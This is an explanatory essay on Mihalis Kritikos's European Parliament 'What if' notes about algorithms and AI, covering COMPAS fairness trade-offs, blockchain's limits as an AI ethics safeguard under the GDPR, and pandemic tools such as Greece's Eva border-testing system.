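# Mihalis Kritikos's "What if" notes on algorithms and AI for the European Parliament

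## What a "What if" note is and how it reaches MEPs

"What if" notes are two-page papers in which European Parliament staff introduce a technology to Members (MEPs) and suggest what lawmakers might do about it. Each is titled with a hypothetical question. Between 2018 and 2020, Mihalis Kritikos, then a legal and ethics adviser at the Parliament, wrote at least seven on technology ethics, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). They cover whether algorithms can follow ethical principles, blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant record of transactions) as a safeguard for AI, and AI in the Covid-19 pandemic. The EU has since legislated on much of this, mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is.

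The notes come from the staff of STOA, the Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The initials come from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The Parliament set up STOA in 1987 to obtain independent assessments of new technologies, and by January 2021 it had 27 members: a Vice-President of the Parliament and 26 MEPs from eleven committees, according to STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), a list of the Parliament's publications on AI. The panel decides which projects to run, and officials in the Scientific Foresight Unit do the daily work. The unit is part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department.

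Kritikos was one of those officials. A CV on the International Hellenic University's website lists a doctorate in technology law from the London School of Economics, a period at the law firm White & Case and several years of teaching EU law. At the Parliament, he wrote short notes under his own name and managed longer studies by outside experts, including the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020). According to the staff list in STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), he left the unit on 17 May 2021, a few weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. He then worked on AI ethics in the Commission's research directorate. In September 2024 ELIAMEP (2024), a Greek think tank where Kritikos is a senior research fellow, announced his appointment as Secretary of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the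 Commission's President.

### A teaser for busy politicians

The unit launched the series in May 2015 with a note on drone deliveries. That August, *‘What if …?’, an EPRS publication on techno-scientific issues for non-experts* (Van Woensel and Garrido-Lestache, 2015) described the notes as "teasers and awareness-raisers" for MEPs. The plan was that a Member who read one could then ask a more precise question about the technology, and the unit could answer it with a full foresight project, in which several kinds of experts work out policy options.

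The unit chose topics for their relevance to EU politics, citizens and Members' home constituencies, and from September 2015 it aimed for one note a month. The European Parliament's *What if policy anticipated advances in science and technology?*, a later podcast, describes the series in much the same way, as a monthly publication to draw Members' attention to new developments. The topics varied widely, and European Sources Online's *At a Glance* archive, an outside catalogue of the series, has entries from 2017 and 2018 on laboratory-grown meat, levitating trains and 3D-printed body parts.

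### What fits on two pages

In the original design, a note had four parts. The first described the technology, and the second covered current developments and expectations, based on the views of researchers and companies. The third covered ethical and social concerns, and the fourth covered "anticipatory law-making", meaning possible legal responses to harms that had not yet occurred. By 2021, STOA was describing the notes as having three parts, with developments and concerns combined.

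The merger gave authors more freedom over balance, and Kritikos used it quite differently in two notes from December 2020. *What if AI could improve thermal imaging, to help fight coronavirus?* (Kritikos, 2020) sets the advantages of fever-detecting cameras against the doubts of aviation, health and medical-device authorities. *What if blockchain could guarantee ethical AI?* (Kritikos, 2020) devotes the same part almost entirely to benefits. It covers blockchain's own problems, such as its energy use and appeal to criminals, in one sentence of the introduction.

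The thermal-imaging note is a good example of the format. It begins with a summary, then explains how the cameras work and asks four questions, including whether the cameras are mature enough to serve as medical devices. The middle part is headed "Potential impacts and developments". In the last part, "Anticipatory policy-making", Kritikos discusses technical standards, data protection and safeguards. He ends by recommending that a health professional check anyone the camera flags.

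The 2018 notes have the same structure under different headings, most of them questions. The middle part of *What if technologies challenged our ethical norms?* (Kritikos, 2018) is headed "Can technology challenge established ethical norms and structures?" The last part of the next note, *What if algorithms could abide by ethical principles?* (Kritikos, 2018), is headed "What does developing ethical algorithms mean for European policy-making?"

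The notes cite sources through links in the text, with no footnotes or bibliography. The thermal-imaging note has about 25 links, which lead to the US Food and Drug Administration and five national data protection authorities, but also to news reports, a market-research firm's white paper and a facial-recognition company's news page. Readers have to click a link to see what kind of source supports a claim. The links are lost in print, and the unit planned a printed version of the series.

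A disclaimer at the foot of the second page describes the document as background material for the Parliament's Members and staff. It states that the content is the "sole responsibility of its author(s)" and that no opinion in the document represents an official position of the Parliament.

An MEP can learn from so short a paper what a technology does, who already uses it, what critics object to and which laws may apply. That is useful to someone with ten minutes before a committee meeting. The paper has no room for the account of methods and findings or the assessment of several policy options found in STOA's full studies (a separate four-page brief summarises the options). Kritikos does not explain in the notes how he searched for evidence or why he chose one source over another. He does not compare his proposals with alternatives or give probabilities for outcomes. The blockchain note uses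 "could" about eighteen times, and a reader cannot tell from the word whether Kritikos thinks a given benefit is likely or only possible.

Kritikos often asks questions where a study would have analysis. The body of the thermal-imaging note contains ten, and one paragraph of the algorithms note contains six, including whether societies share any universal moral standards that a programmer could codify. He leaves many of them open, which seems reasonable in a teaser because the Member can take the question to an expert or to the Commission. The missing analysis matters more when a note ends in a proposal. Kritikos ends the blockchain note by suggesting EU-wide pilot platforms that would combine blockchain with AI, but he gives no cost, no test of success and no cheaper option.

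### The seven notes

The table lists the notes on ethics, algorithms and AI that carry Kritikos's name as author.

| Date | Question in the title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | What if technologies challenged our ethical norms? | How new technologies change moral norms |
| November 2018 | What if algorithms could abide by ethical principles? | Bias, audits and oversight of algorithms |
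| March 2020 | What if we could fight coronavirus with artificial intelligence? | AI tools in the first weeks of the pandemic |
| December 2020 | What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop … Covid-19? | Contact details that travellers give to health authorities |
| December 2020 | What if artificial intelligence in medical imaging could accelerate Covid-19 treatment? | AI analysis of medical scans |
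| December 2020 | What if AI could improve thermal imaging, to help fight coronavirus? | Fever cameras at entrances |
| December 2020 | What if blockchain could guarantee ethical AI? | Blockchain as a safeguard for AI |

Kritikos also wrote other "What if" notes. In June 2018 he published two on law, *What if technologies shaped the law?* (Kritikos, 2018) and *What if law shaped technologies?* (Kritikos, 2018). His colleague Boucher had covered similar questions for the series a few months earlier in *What if all technologies were inherently social?* (Boucher, 2018), so a note's subject doesn't reliably indicate who wrote it.

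The unit published "What if technologies had their own ethical standards?" in September 2018 as a companion to the note on ethical norms, but the table omits it because its authorship is uncertain. Kritikos is the most likely author, since he had written both notes in the pair on law that summer and the Parliament's document numbers for the two ethics notes are consecutive. However, the joint catalogue entry for the ethics notes lists only the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) as author, and STOA's own list of AI publications has no personal names.

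### From the Parliament's website to a reader

The Parliament's Think Tank site, which carries EPRS publications, hosts the official version of each note as a PDF. The unit also posts the text on the EPRS blog, with the author's name above it and a link to the official version below. The blockchain note appeared there on 26 December 2020, the day after Christmas, when fewer MEPs were likely to see it.

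Many notes get a podcast. Most science podcasts from the European Parliamentary Research Service draw on the series, according to the web page for one of them, *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* In January 2021 STOA put six of Kritikos's seven notes, all but the one on ethical norms, in its AI repository alongside the long studies. It also invited readers to sign up for an e-mail alert on new AI publications. An MEP or assistant looking for the Parliament's research on AI could easily have found the notes there.

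The notes also circulate outside the Parliament, often without the author's name. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which links offices like STOA's in different countries, lists STOA's *What if blockchain could guarantee ethical AI?* (2020) in its database as a "policy brief" from an institute, with no personal author. The Living Library, an American website about governance, reposted the opening lines of the companion note as *What if technologies had their own ethical standards* and credited them only to "European Parliament".

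It is unknown how many people read the notes. In its annual report for 2021, STOA counted more than 233,640 views of its blog and website, up from more than 120,000 in 2020. Those totals cover everything it put online, including studies, event pages and articles. In 2021 it issued 46 publications, ten of them "What if" notes, and 29 blog posts. The report's chapter on communication gives no figure for any single note and does not separate MEPs from the general public. Four of Kritikos's seven notes appeared in December 2020, so 2021 was their first full year online, but their share of the views is unknown.

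Even a good count of readers would measure only distribution. Evidence of influence would include a committee report that cites a note, an amendment that takes up one of its proposals, or a foresight project that began with a Member's question about it. In 2015, the purpose of the series was to prompt questions that could lead to such projects, and view counts cannot show whether any did.

According to his CV, Kritikos's work has included "contributing to the drafting" of more than 15 Parliament reports and resolutions, in fields that include AI, robots and blockchain, but the CV does not name them. Even if the number is right, it does not show that his notes influenced those texts. It concerns his work as an adviser, and an adviser can shape a resolution in meetings and drafts without anyone opening a two-page note. Where the notes and the resolutions are visibly connected, the resolution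 came first. In September 2018 Kritikos praised a robotics resolution that the Parliament had adopted in 2017, and in December 2020 he cited one on AI ethics from that October.

### A lost disclaimer

The clearest case of someone reusing a note and getting its status wrong also involves the October 2020 resolution. *How Blockchain solves the AI ethics problem* is an undated post on the blog of Humans.ai, a company with a blockchain platform and a crypto token to promote. Its opening sentence attributes to a Parliament resolution the view that "blockchain could be seen as a means to ensure that AI is deployed" ethically, under certain specific conditions. The quoted words appear in the introduction to Kritikos's blockchain note, and the rest of the sentence is nearly the same. Further down, the post describes AI firms that "obtain trustworthy data directly from their creators", which is also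 word for word from the note.

The resolution is a very different kind of document, in which MEPs asked the Commission to propose a framework of ethical principles and legal obligations for AI. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), a summary of the adopted text, records that MEPs adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

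Kritikos cites this resolution only once, near the end of the note, for ethics by design, the practice of building ethical requirements into a technology during its development. He suggests that blockchain could become part of the ethics-by-design approach, then writes in the next sentence that the Parliament has repeatedly proposed "this concept", most recently in the resolution. The mix-up could come from a hasty reading of "this concept" as blockchain.

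The matching words leave little doubt that the company's sentence came from the note, but they do not show whether the resolution itself mentions blockchain. The company's post goes further and claims that the Parliament adopted a resolution "recommending the use of the blockchain" as a foundation for honest AI. Nothing in Kritikos's note supports that claim. The company had presented one official's suggestion as the will of 559 MEPs. The disclaimer might have prevented this, but it is in the small print of the PDF, and the blog post of the blockchain note does not repeat it.

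## Can ethics be built into an algorithm?

In the earliest of the seven notes, from September 2018, Kritikos argues that new technologies change the moral norms by which people judge them. He writes that most ethicists and regulators treat moral beliefs as if technology had no effect on them. His examples include wearable cameras, which complicate the usual rules on informed consent and anonymity, and robots, which call into question ideas about who is responsible for an action. He also cites research in which people facing a hard moral dilemma were more likely to choose the utilitarian answer (the one with the best overall outcome) on a smartphone than on a personal computer.

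These examples support a weaker claim than the one he makes. A camera worn in the street records passers-by who haven't been asked, so consent becomes harder to obtain, but people may value consent as much as before. The smartphone result could reflect how people answer questions on a small screen rather than a lasting change in their beliefs. His practical conclusion still holds, because a rule that no longer fits the technology needs revising whether or not the value behind it has changed.

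Before the EU funds a research proposal, reviewers screen it against a list of ethical values, rights and principles. Kritikos considers these lists increasingly incomplete because they treat morality as static. He calls this approach "ethics as a constraint", in which researchers get approval at the outset, as they would for a clinical trial or an animal experiment, and ethics is mostly a legal hurdle. Under ethics by design, developers would instead consider values throughout their work. He also wants procedures with no fixed ranking of principles, so that people can settle conflicts between values in context. In addition, he suggests new principles, such as a right not to be measured.

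Kritikos does not address the problem that the values developers build into a product can become outdated, just as a checklist can. They may also be harder to correct, because someone has to change the product and not just a form. Developers also have to decide in advance which principle prevails when two conflict, because the software makes thousands of decisions.

### How bias gets into a system

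In November 2018 Kritikos described how algorithms can go wrong in roughly four steps. Developers make value judgments when they decide which data to include and how much weight to give each factor. If the data are biased or incomplete, the statistical model will be flawed. An organisation that uses the model without impact assessments, audits or oversight can reinforce existing prejudice, perhaps invisibly. Finally, people could lose control over decisions, especially if algorithms start to create new algorithms.

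His examples mostly concern the middle of this chain. He mentions evidence that US credit-scoring systems discriminate against communities of colour. He also describes UK councils that, short of money, were developing software to predict which families needed attention from child services, and warns that this could invade privacy and stigmatise some groups. He gives no example of the last step, the loss of human control.

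Kritikos lists Volkswagen's emissions software among "algorithmic tragedies" caused by ethical shortcomings, next to policing software that appears biased against black people. Volkswagen's software cut a car's nitrogen oxide emissions during official tests so that the car would pass. The case fits oddly in this list because the software did what its makers wanted. Better training data or a more diverse team would not obviously have helped. Deliberate cheating calls for independent testing and penalties, while unintended bias requires someone to look for errors the developers did not know about.

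The note is better on the choices involved. Kritikos asks whether developers could encode principles such as fairness and privacy, and if so, which principles, and who should choose and weigh them. He also asks whether the people affected would have any influence. He mentions an "ethical knob", a setting that could govern how a self-driving car behaves, which raises the same issue because somebody has to decide where to set it.

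### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The most prominent case in the note is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Kritikos writes that in 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found evidence of racial bias in the tool, but that US judges use it more and more. He does not mention that the tool's maker, Northpointe, disputed the finding.

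For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or above as "higher risk". The table gives the results, with the share who reoffended calculated from ProPublica's counts.

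| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were more likely than black ones to get a low score. Northpointe cited the last row. A higher-risk score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups, so a judge could give it the same weight for either. ProPublica replied that the test might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

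Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results are connected by a simple equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

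The equation follows from counting people. For example, a tool might have a PPV and a TPR of 0.7 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Since 70% of all flags are correct, the tool flags 500 people in total, 150 of them wrongly. Those 150 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and 90 of the 700 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 13%.

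So flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second. Equalising the error rates makes a flag less reliable in the second group. If the tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, about 78% of flagged people in the first group will reoffend, but only 60% in the second. A developer could instead keep flags equally reliable and equalise only the false positive rates, but the tool would then catch a different share of reoffenders in each group. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

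The Broward figures fit the equation. The difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders (72% against 52%). The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this effect.

The underlying data have two problems. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that ProPublica counted arrests, since nobody has a record of all crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will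 rise even if its members behave no differently. Kritikos warns about this kind of biased data, and readers could not detect it from any row in the table, because every rate depends on the same arrest records.

The equation has a fairly clear consequence for Kritikos's question about encoding fairness. A programmer can build in equal predictive value or equal error rates, but not both when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Neither a diverse team nor transparent code changes this. Someone has to choose between the two, and Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

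The right choice probably depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates can lead to heavier average penalties for one group, even among people who do not reoffend. US federal courts instead use one tool to direct risk-reduction efforts, so a high score may bring something closer to a benefit, and a reoffender whom the tool misses loses out on help.

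Kritikos was therefore right to ask who should choose and weigh the principles. But he presented COMPAS simply as a biased tool, leaving out Northpointe's reply and Chouldechova's paper, which together show why the question is hard. Both were public more than a year before his note, and a sentence on them would have fitted on its two pages. It would also have helped with the audits he recommends, because an auditor cannot pass or fail a system like COMPAS until someone has decided which measure of fairness to use.

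### From untampered data to ethical AI

In his December 2020 note on blockchain, Kritikos is more optimistic about a technical aid. He suggests that blockchain could help developers meet ethical demands for good data, transparency and explanations.

Blockchains make it hard to change old records unnoticed. They rely on hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. If one character of the data changes, the recalculated hash will almost certainly be different. A blockchain groups records into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. If someone alters an old record, that block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Many participants also hold copies of the whole chain, so the altered version will differ from theirs.

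Kritikos reasons that because nobody can secretly tamper with the records, users can trust the data and share them more freely. He suggests this could help make the data behind AI systems dependable and even "bias-free". If the chain also held permanent records of all the data, variables and processes behind an AI system's decisions, people could audit every step. He writes that this would help the public understand machine-learning decisions and could solve the "black box" problem, in which even experts often cannot explain why a complex model produced a given result.

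The argument fails because data that nobody has tampered with can still be biased. If Broward County had recorded every arrest on a blockchain, nobody could have quietly changed the records later, but they would still include arrests that resulted from heavier policing, and a model trained on them would learn the same pattern. People who work on blockchains call this general difficulty the oracle problem, after the "oracles" that bring outside information onto a chain. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) explains that a blockchain cannot itself verify such information, so if bad data goes in, bad data comes out.

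Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a long survey of the field. They write that a blockchain offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", and will preserve an error permanently. They list the idea that blockchains can solve bias in AI as one of five common misconceptions and half-truths. Bias mostly arises in training, and developers reduce it by changing how they train or run the model, which a shared ledger does not do. These critics are hardly hostile to the technology, since many work at blockchain companies or at a research initiative for cryptocurrencies, and one of the survey's two editors is chief scientist at a blockchain firm.

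The claim about explanations has a similar gap. A blockchain entry might state that a certain model received a certain input and returned a certain output. According to Allen and colleagues, the entry alone does not prove that the model produced that output. Proving it requires special hardware or computationally intensive cryptography. Even with proof, the entry would not explain the result. A judge who looked up a defendant's COMPAS record would see the input and the score, but would not know why the score was 8 rather than 4. Nor can an auditor work out a model's behaviour from its training data alone, because the training procedure also matters, and most training involves randomness that makes an exact repeat infeasible.

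Some of what Kritikos hopes for needs only good records. He writes that auditors could use them to spot biased algorithms, and the COMPAS case supports him. ProPublica's reporters had to match scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and they found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. A reliable log linking each score to its outcome would have made their work easier, but so would a well-kept court database. A blockchain helps mainly when auditors have reason to fear that whoever keeps the records might alter them.

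### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A permanent record is also a legal problem if it concerns a person. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, people can in certain circumstances require an organisation to correct or erase their data. Kritikos lists privacy among the note's concerns about blockchain but does not mention this right, and he counts "immutability" among the technology's advantages.

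Kritikos knew about the conflict between blockchain and the GDPR. He was the official responsible for *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation*, a European Parliamentary Research Service study by the legal scholar Michèle Finck, which STOA published in July 2019. Finck explained that the GDPR is based on the assumption that organisations can change or erase data, while blockchains are designed to make this difficult. She concluded that a hash of personal data probably still counts as personal data. She did not consider blockchains and the GDPR incompatible in general. She wanted case-by-case assessment, guidance from regulators and research into blockchains that comply by design, and she thought the technology might even give people more control over their data. The blockchain note came out 17 months later, and including one sentence from this study would have changed its message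 considerably.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, did not open draft guidance to consultation until April 2025, and adopted the final text in July 2026. In *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the EDPB accepts that deleting data from a chain may be technically impracticable, but not that this excuses breaking the law. Organisations must plan for erasure from the start and be able to make any personal data on the chain anonymous when someone validly asks for erasure.

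The EDPB advises against putting personal data on a chain as plain text, in encrypted form or as ordinary hashes. If an organisation must use a blockchain, it should keep the data elsewhere and put only a proof of their existence on the chain, such as a hash made with a secret key. When a person asks for erasure, the organisation deletes the data and the key, and what remains on the chain should no longer be traceable to anyone. The regulators also want organisations to check accuracy very carefully before recording anything, because their options for fixing errors afterwards are limited. In some cases an organisation can correct a mistake by adding a new entry, but the old one stays visible.

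This design may satisfy the GDPR, but it undermines the audit trail Kritikos wanted, an unalterable record of all the data behind an AI decision. With the data off the chain, auditors depend on whoever stores them. Once that organisation erases someone's file, the entry left on the chain can no longer show what information the system used. A developer cannot make a person's data both erasable and permanently available for inspection. The EDPB recommends that organisations consider other tools if they do not need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

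### What blockchain can add

More recent research gives blockchain a narrower but still useful role than Kritikos did. Most of the papers in the systematic review *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution* (2026) concern the security of data flows, including records of where data came from and audit trails. Allen and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model for anyone to download and publishes its hash on a blockchain, so users can check that their copy is authentic. Developers could also commit publicly to the training data and safeguards they say they used, which would make it harder to change their account later. For large models, however, storing and checking this much material is expensive, and existing systems seem to keep much of it off the chain.

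*The Persistence of the Opposites* (Comegna, 2025) makes probably the best legal case for combining blockchain and AI. It proposes using blockchain to keep an audit trail and separate "explainable AI" methods to interpret a model's decisions, which together would help companies meet the AI Act's transparency rules. This avoids Kritikos's mistake of expecting a blockchain record to explain a decision. The proposal still needs testing, and Comegna acknowledges problems with energy use, scale and data quality. Energy use is a weaker objection than it was for early blockchains, since some newer designs use far less power.

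A more ambitious idea is to let people vote on an AI system's ethical rules and store the result as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met. Neulinger, Sparer and colleagues reviewed the literature on using blockchain to align AI with human values in *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?*. In Penn State's *Q&A*, an interview about the review, co-author Dusan Ramljak says such votes could make AI development more democratic, and that blockchain's security makes training data harder to manipulate. Ramljak adds that countries and cultures rank values differently, so any framework would have to be flexible.

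Voting would give one answer to Kritikos's 2018 question about who chooses the principles. Broward County's residents could vote on whether a risk score should have equal error rates or equal predictive value. They would still have to give up one of the two, and someone would have to decide whether defendants and victims get a say. They could also use paper ballots. Allen and colleagues point out that none of these voting methods needs a blockchain, and that blockchains are not yet ready to enforce the results on large AI systems. Automatic enforcement also fits poorly with the September 2018 note, in which Kritikos wanted ethical procedures that people could keep revising.

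The EU has since built blockchain projects, but they are more general than the pilot platforms in the blockchain note. Comegna describes a shared infrastructure for public services such as identity checks, and a regulatory sandbox, launched in 2023, where companies can test cross-border uses in contact with regulators. A pilot of Kritikos's proposal would be worth the money only if it included a comparison. Its organisers could give one group of auditors an AI system's records on a blockchain and another group the same records in an ordinary database with digital signatures. They could then see which group finds more errors and whether records in either system can be erased on request.

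## AI in the pandemic: four notes and the evidence that followed

Kritikos's four pandemic notes are about tools that governments and hospitals had already started to use, so readers can compare his expectations with what happened. The first appeared on 10 March 2020, a day before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic. The other three came out that December.

### Early warnings and emergency surveillance

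In the March note, *What if we could fight coronavirus with artificial intelligence?*, Kritikos (2020) reported that AI systems had warned of the virus spreading beyond China more than a week before international organisations released official information. A health-monitoring start-up had correctly predicted the spread, partly with software that analyses text. But one correct forecast is weak evidence that a warning system works. A health ministry would also need to know how many outbreaks the software had missed and how often it had raised false alarms, and Kritikos gave neither figure.

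He also hoped that AI could read lung scans, search for drugs and predict which groups were most at risk. *Automating COVID responses* (2021), a report by Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes how the UK later used an algorithm called QCOVID to identify 1.7 million high-risk people whom the health authorities had missed. The authorities asked them to shield at home and gave about 820,000 of them priority for vaccination. Scientists disagreed about the tool's reliability, and in 2021 there was too little data to judge its results. Overall, the report concludes that some automated systems probably saved lives, but that there was not enough evidence to call them necessary.

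Much of the March note is about surveillance. At a Beijing railway station, the search company Baidu was using infrared cameras and facial recognition to scan more than 200 people a minute. In Moscow, authorities were searching camera footage for recent arrivals from China who should have been in quarantine. Kritikos accepts that governments may limit rights during an outbreak, and cites the Siracusa Principles, which set out when states may restrict civil and political rights. But he wants each measure to be necessary, proportionate and the least restrictive of the effective options.

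He does not apply this test to his examples, but the Moscow case shows how it works. The system might be necessary if people were leaving quarantine and infecting others. To judge proportionality, officials would have to weigh the infections prevented against the scanning of everyone who passed a camera, most of whom were under no restriction. Phone calls and home visits would have affected only people in quarantine, so facial recognition probably fails the last part of the test unless officials could show that those methods failed.

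Kritikos also warned of "mission creep", in which emergency tools spread to other uses and become permanent. He argued that governments were adopting tracking tools on a massive scale while ethical rules for AI were fragmented and no comprehensive human rights framework covered outbreak surveillance. He proposed coordinated risk assessment, a strict reading of the public-health exemptions in data protection law, and safeguards in future EU legislation on AI. He did not suggest expiry dates, which would have been a more direct way to stop temporary measures from becoming permanent.

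Events in Belgium partly support him. Appelman and colleagues describe how a certificate app meant for safe travel within the EU became a requirement at events with 3,000 or more people, and from November 2021 at bars, restaurants and fitness centres. Belgian police also used cameras intended for serious crime and terrorism to check compliance with Covid-19 rules. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Stress Test on the Right to Protection* reports that a ministerial decision in Greece allowed the authorities to keep records on Covid-19 patients until 20 years after their death.

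Greece, however, dropped its system of text-message permits for leaving home in May 2021, and Belgian police did not carry out plans to monitor the population indiscriminately with drones. Both accounts date from 2021, when the pandemic was still under way, so they can show that emergency tools spread but not whether they became permanent. Few of these examples involve AI, so a law aimed only at AI would not have covered most of them. The Belgian certificate was a QR code, and the Greek problem was a retention rule for a patient registry.

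### How Eva chose whom to test

The first December note, *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread* (Kritikos, 2020), is about the forms on which travellers give their contact details and itinerary so that health authorities can trace them. Kritikos calls machine learning "essential" for the widespread and effective use of these forms. That goes too far, since officials don't need an algorithm to phone the passengers who sat near an infected person on a flight. His main example of machine learning is Eva, the system Greece used in 2020 to decide which arrivals to test.

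Greece had far fewer tests than tourists, and laboratory machines had a backlog of three to six months. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, explain how they designed Eva to find as many infected travellers as possible with the tests available. In mathematical terms, it had to choose the number of tests so as to

maximise E[ Σ T(x, e, t) × R(x, t) ]

Here x is a type of traveller, e an entry point and t a day. T is the number of tests given to that type of traveller at that entry point on that day, and R is the probability that such a traveller would test positive. E means the expected value, and the sum covers every type, entry point and day. No entry point could exceed its daily supply of tests or test more people than arrived.

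If officials had known R, they could simply have tested the riskiest types first at each entry point until the tests ran out. But R kept changing, so Eva had to estimate it from the previous 14 days of results, using each traveller's country and region of origin, age group and gender. Travellers came from more than 17,000 regions and only one or two in every 1,000 tested positive, so most regions had too few results for a reliable estimate of their own.

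To deal with this, Eva first grouped travellers into a small number of types using LASSO, a statistical method that discards information that adds little to a prediction. It then used another method, empirical Bayes, to combine each type's results with the pattern across all types, so that one positive result in a small group did not make the whole group look high-risk. Eva gave most tests to high-risk types but kept a few for every other type, because infections could rise unnoticed in an untested group. Laboratories returned results within about two days, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

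Eva ran at all 40 Greek entry points from 6 August to 1 November 2020. During the peak season, until 1 October, it processed about 42,000 forms a day, and Greece tested about 17% of arriving households. Bastani and colleagues estimate that random testing with the same number of tests would have found 54% as many infected travellers, so Greece would have needed about 1.85 times as many tests to match Eva. They also estimate that in the peak season Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as testing based on countries' published cases, deaths or rates of positive tests would have. The researchers suspect that national figures predicted infections among travellers poorly because tourists tend to be younger, richer and more willing to take risks than the people their home countries were testing.

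Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so these comparisons rely on inverse propensity weighting. Suppose Eva tests 500 of 1,000 travellers of one type and finds 10 infections, and tests 200 of 4,000 travellers of a safer type and finds one. Eva tested half of the first group, so its 10 infections stand for about 20. The one infection in the second group also stands for about 20, because Eva tested one traveller in 20. Random testing with the same 700 tests would reach 14% of all 5,000 travellers and find about 5.6 of the estimated 40 infections, compared with Eva's 11.

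The technique works only because Eva tested some people of every type. It is less precise when one positive result represents many untested people, and the 54% estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Eva's designers evaluated the system themselves, although they published data and code that others can check. They measured infections found at the border, not infections prevented inside Greece.

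By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of infected travellers still entered without a positive test when Eva was in use. Testing a random 17% of arrivals should find about 17% of those infected. If that is 54% of the number Eva found, Eva found about 31%. Kritikos was therefore right that border testing should be only one part of a wider response.

### Errors, stigma and the end of Eva

Kritikos worried that travellers would give false phone numbers and that an algorithm still under development would make errors. An error usually mattered less to the traveller than a wrong COMPAS score does to a defendant, since someone wrongly selected by Eva only had an unnecessary swab. Missing an infected person was more serious because it put Greek residents who had never filled in a form at risk.

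He also feared that the system could publicly identify or stigmatise people with a confirmed or suspected infection. Bastani and colleagues show how this could happen even without names. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese region of Gozo on a certain day, anyone with the airline's passenger list could find her test result. Eva received only limited data, with direct identifiers replaced. Kritikos asks for effective anonymisation, but he also suggests collecting the forms and test results in a common European database, which would make a leak or a match with other records more damaging.

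Kritikos does not consider that the test results could harm whole nationalities. In Karagianis's *How AI with MIT Roots Guided Greece's Covid Testing* (2021), Drakopoulos gives the example of finding one infection per 1,000 Germans and 100 per 1,000 Serbians, "so let's consider closing the Serbian border". A system that chose individuals to test could lead to restrictions on everyone from their country, including the healthy majority.

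Kritikos called for caution and algorithmic impact assessments because little was known about how well such systems worked. Appelman and colleagues report that the Hellenic Union of Computer Scientists had similar objections. The government accepted Eva as a free offer from researchers, without open procurement or prior evaluation, before its designers had published the method. Eva's later good results do not justify skipping those checks. A short pilot at a few airports could have compared Eva directly with random testing and avoided the need to estimate the difference afterwards.

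Greece paused Eva on 1 November 2020, when it shut down non-essential travel. By June 2021, Eva was again selecting arrivals for testing, and the authorities could turn away anyone who refused, according to Greek City Times' *Greece is open for tourists* (2021). Later, as vaccines and tests became more available, Greece set Eva aside and required every visitor to show proof of vaccination or a negative test, as one of the researchers told The Batch for *Who Needs a Covid Test?*. This fits the evaluation, in which Eva's advantage over random testing had already fallen from 1.85 to 1.36 times as many infections in the quieter weeks of October, when Greece could test a larger share of arrivals.

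### A fever camera that is 95% accurate

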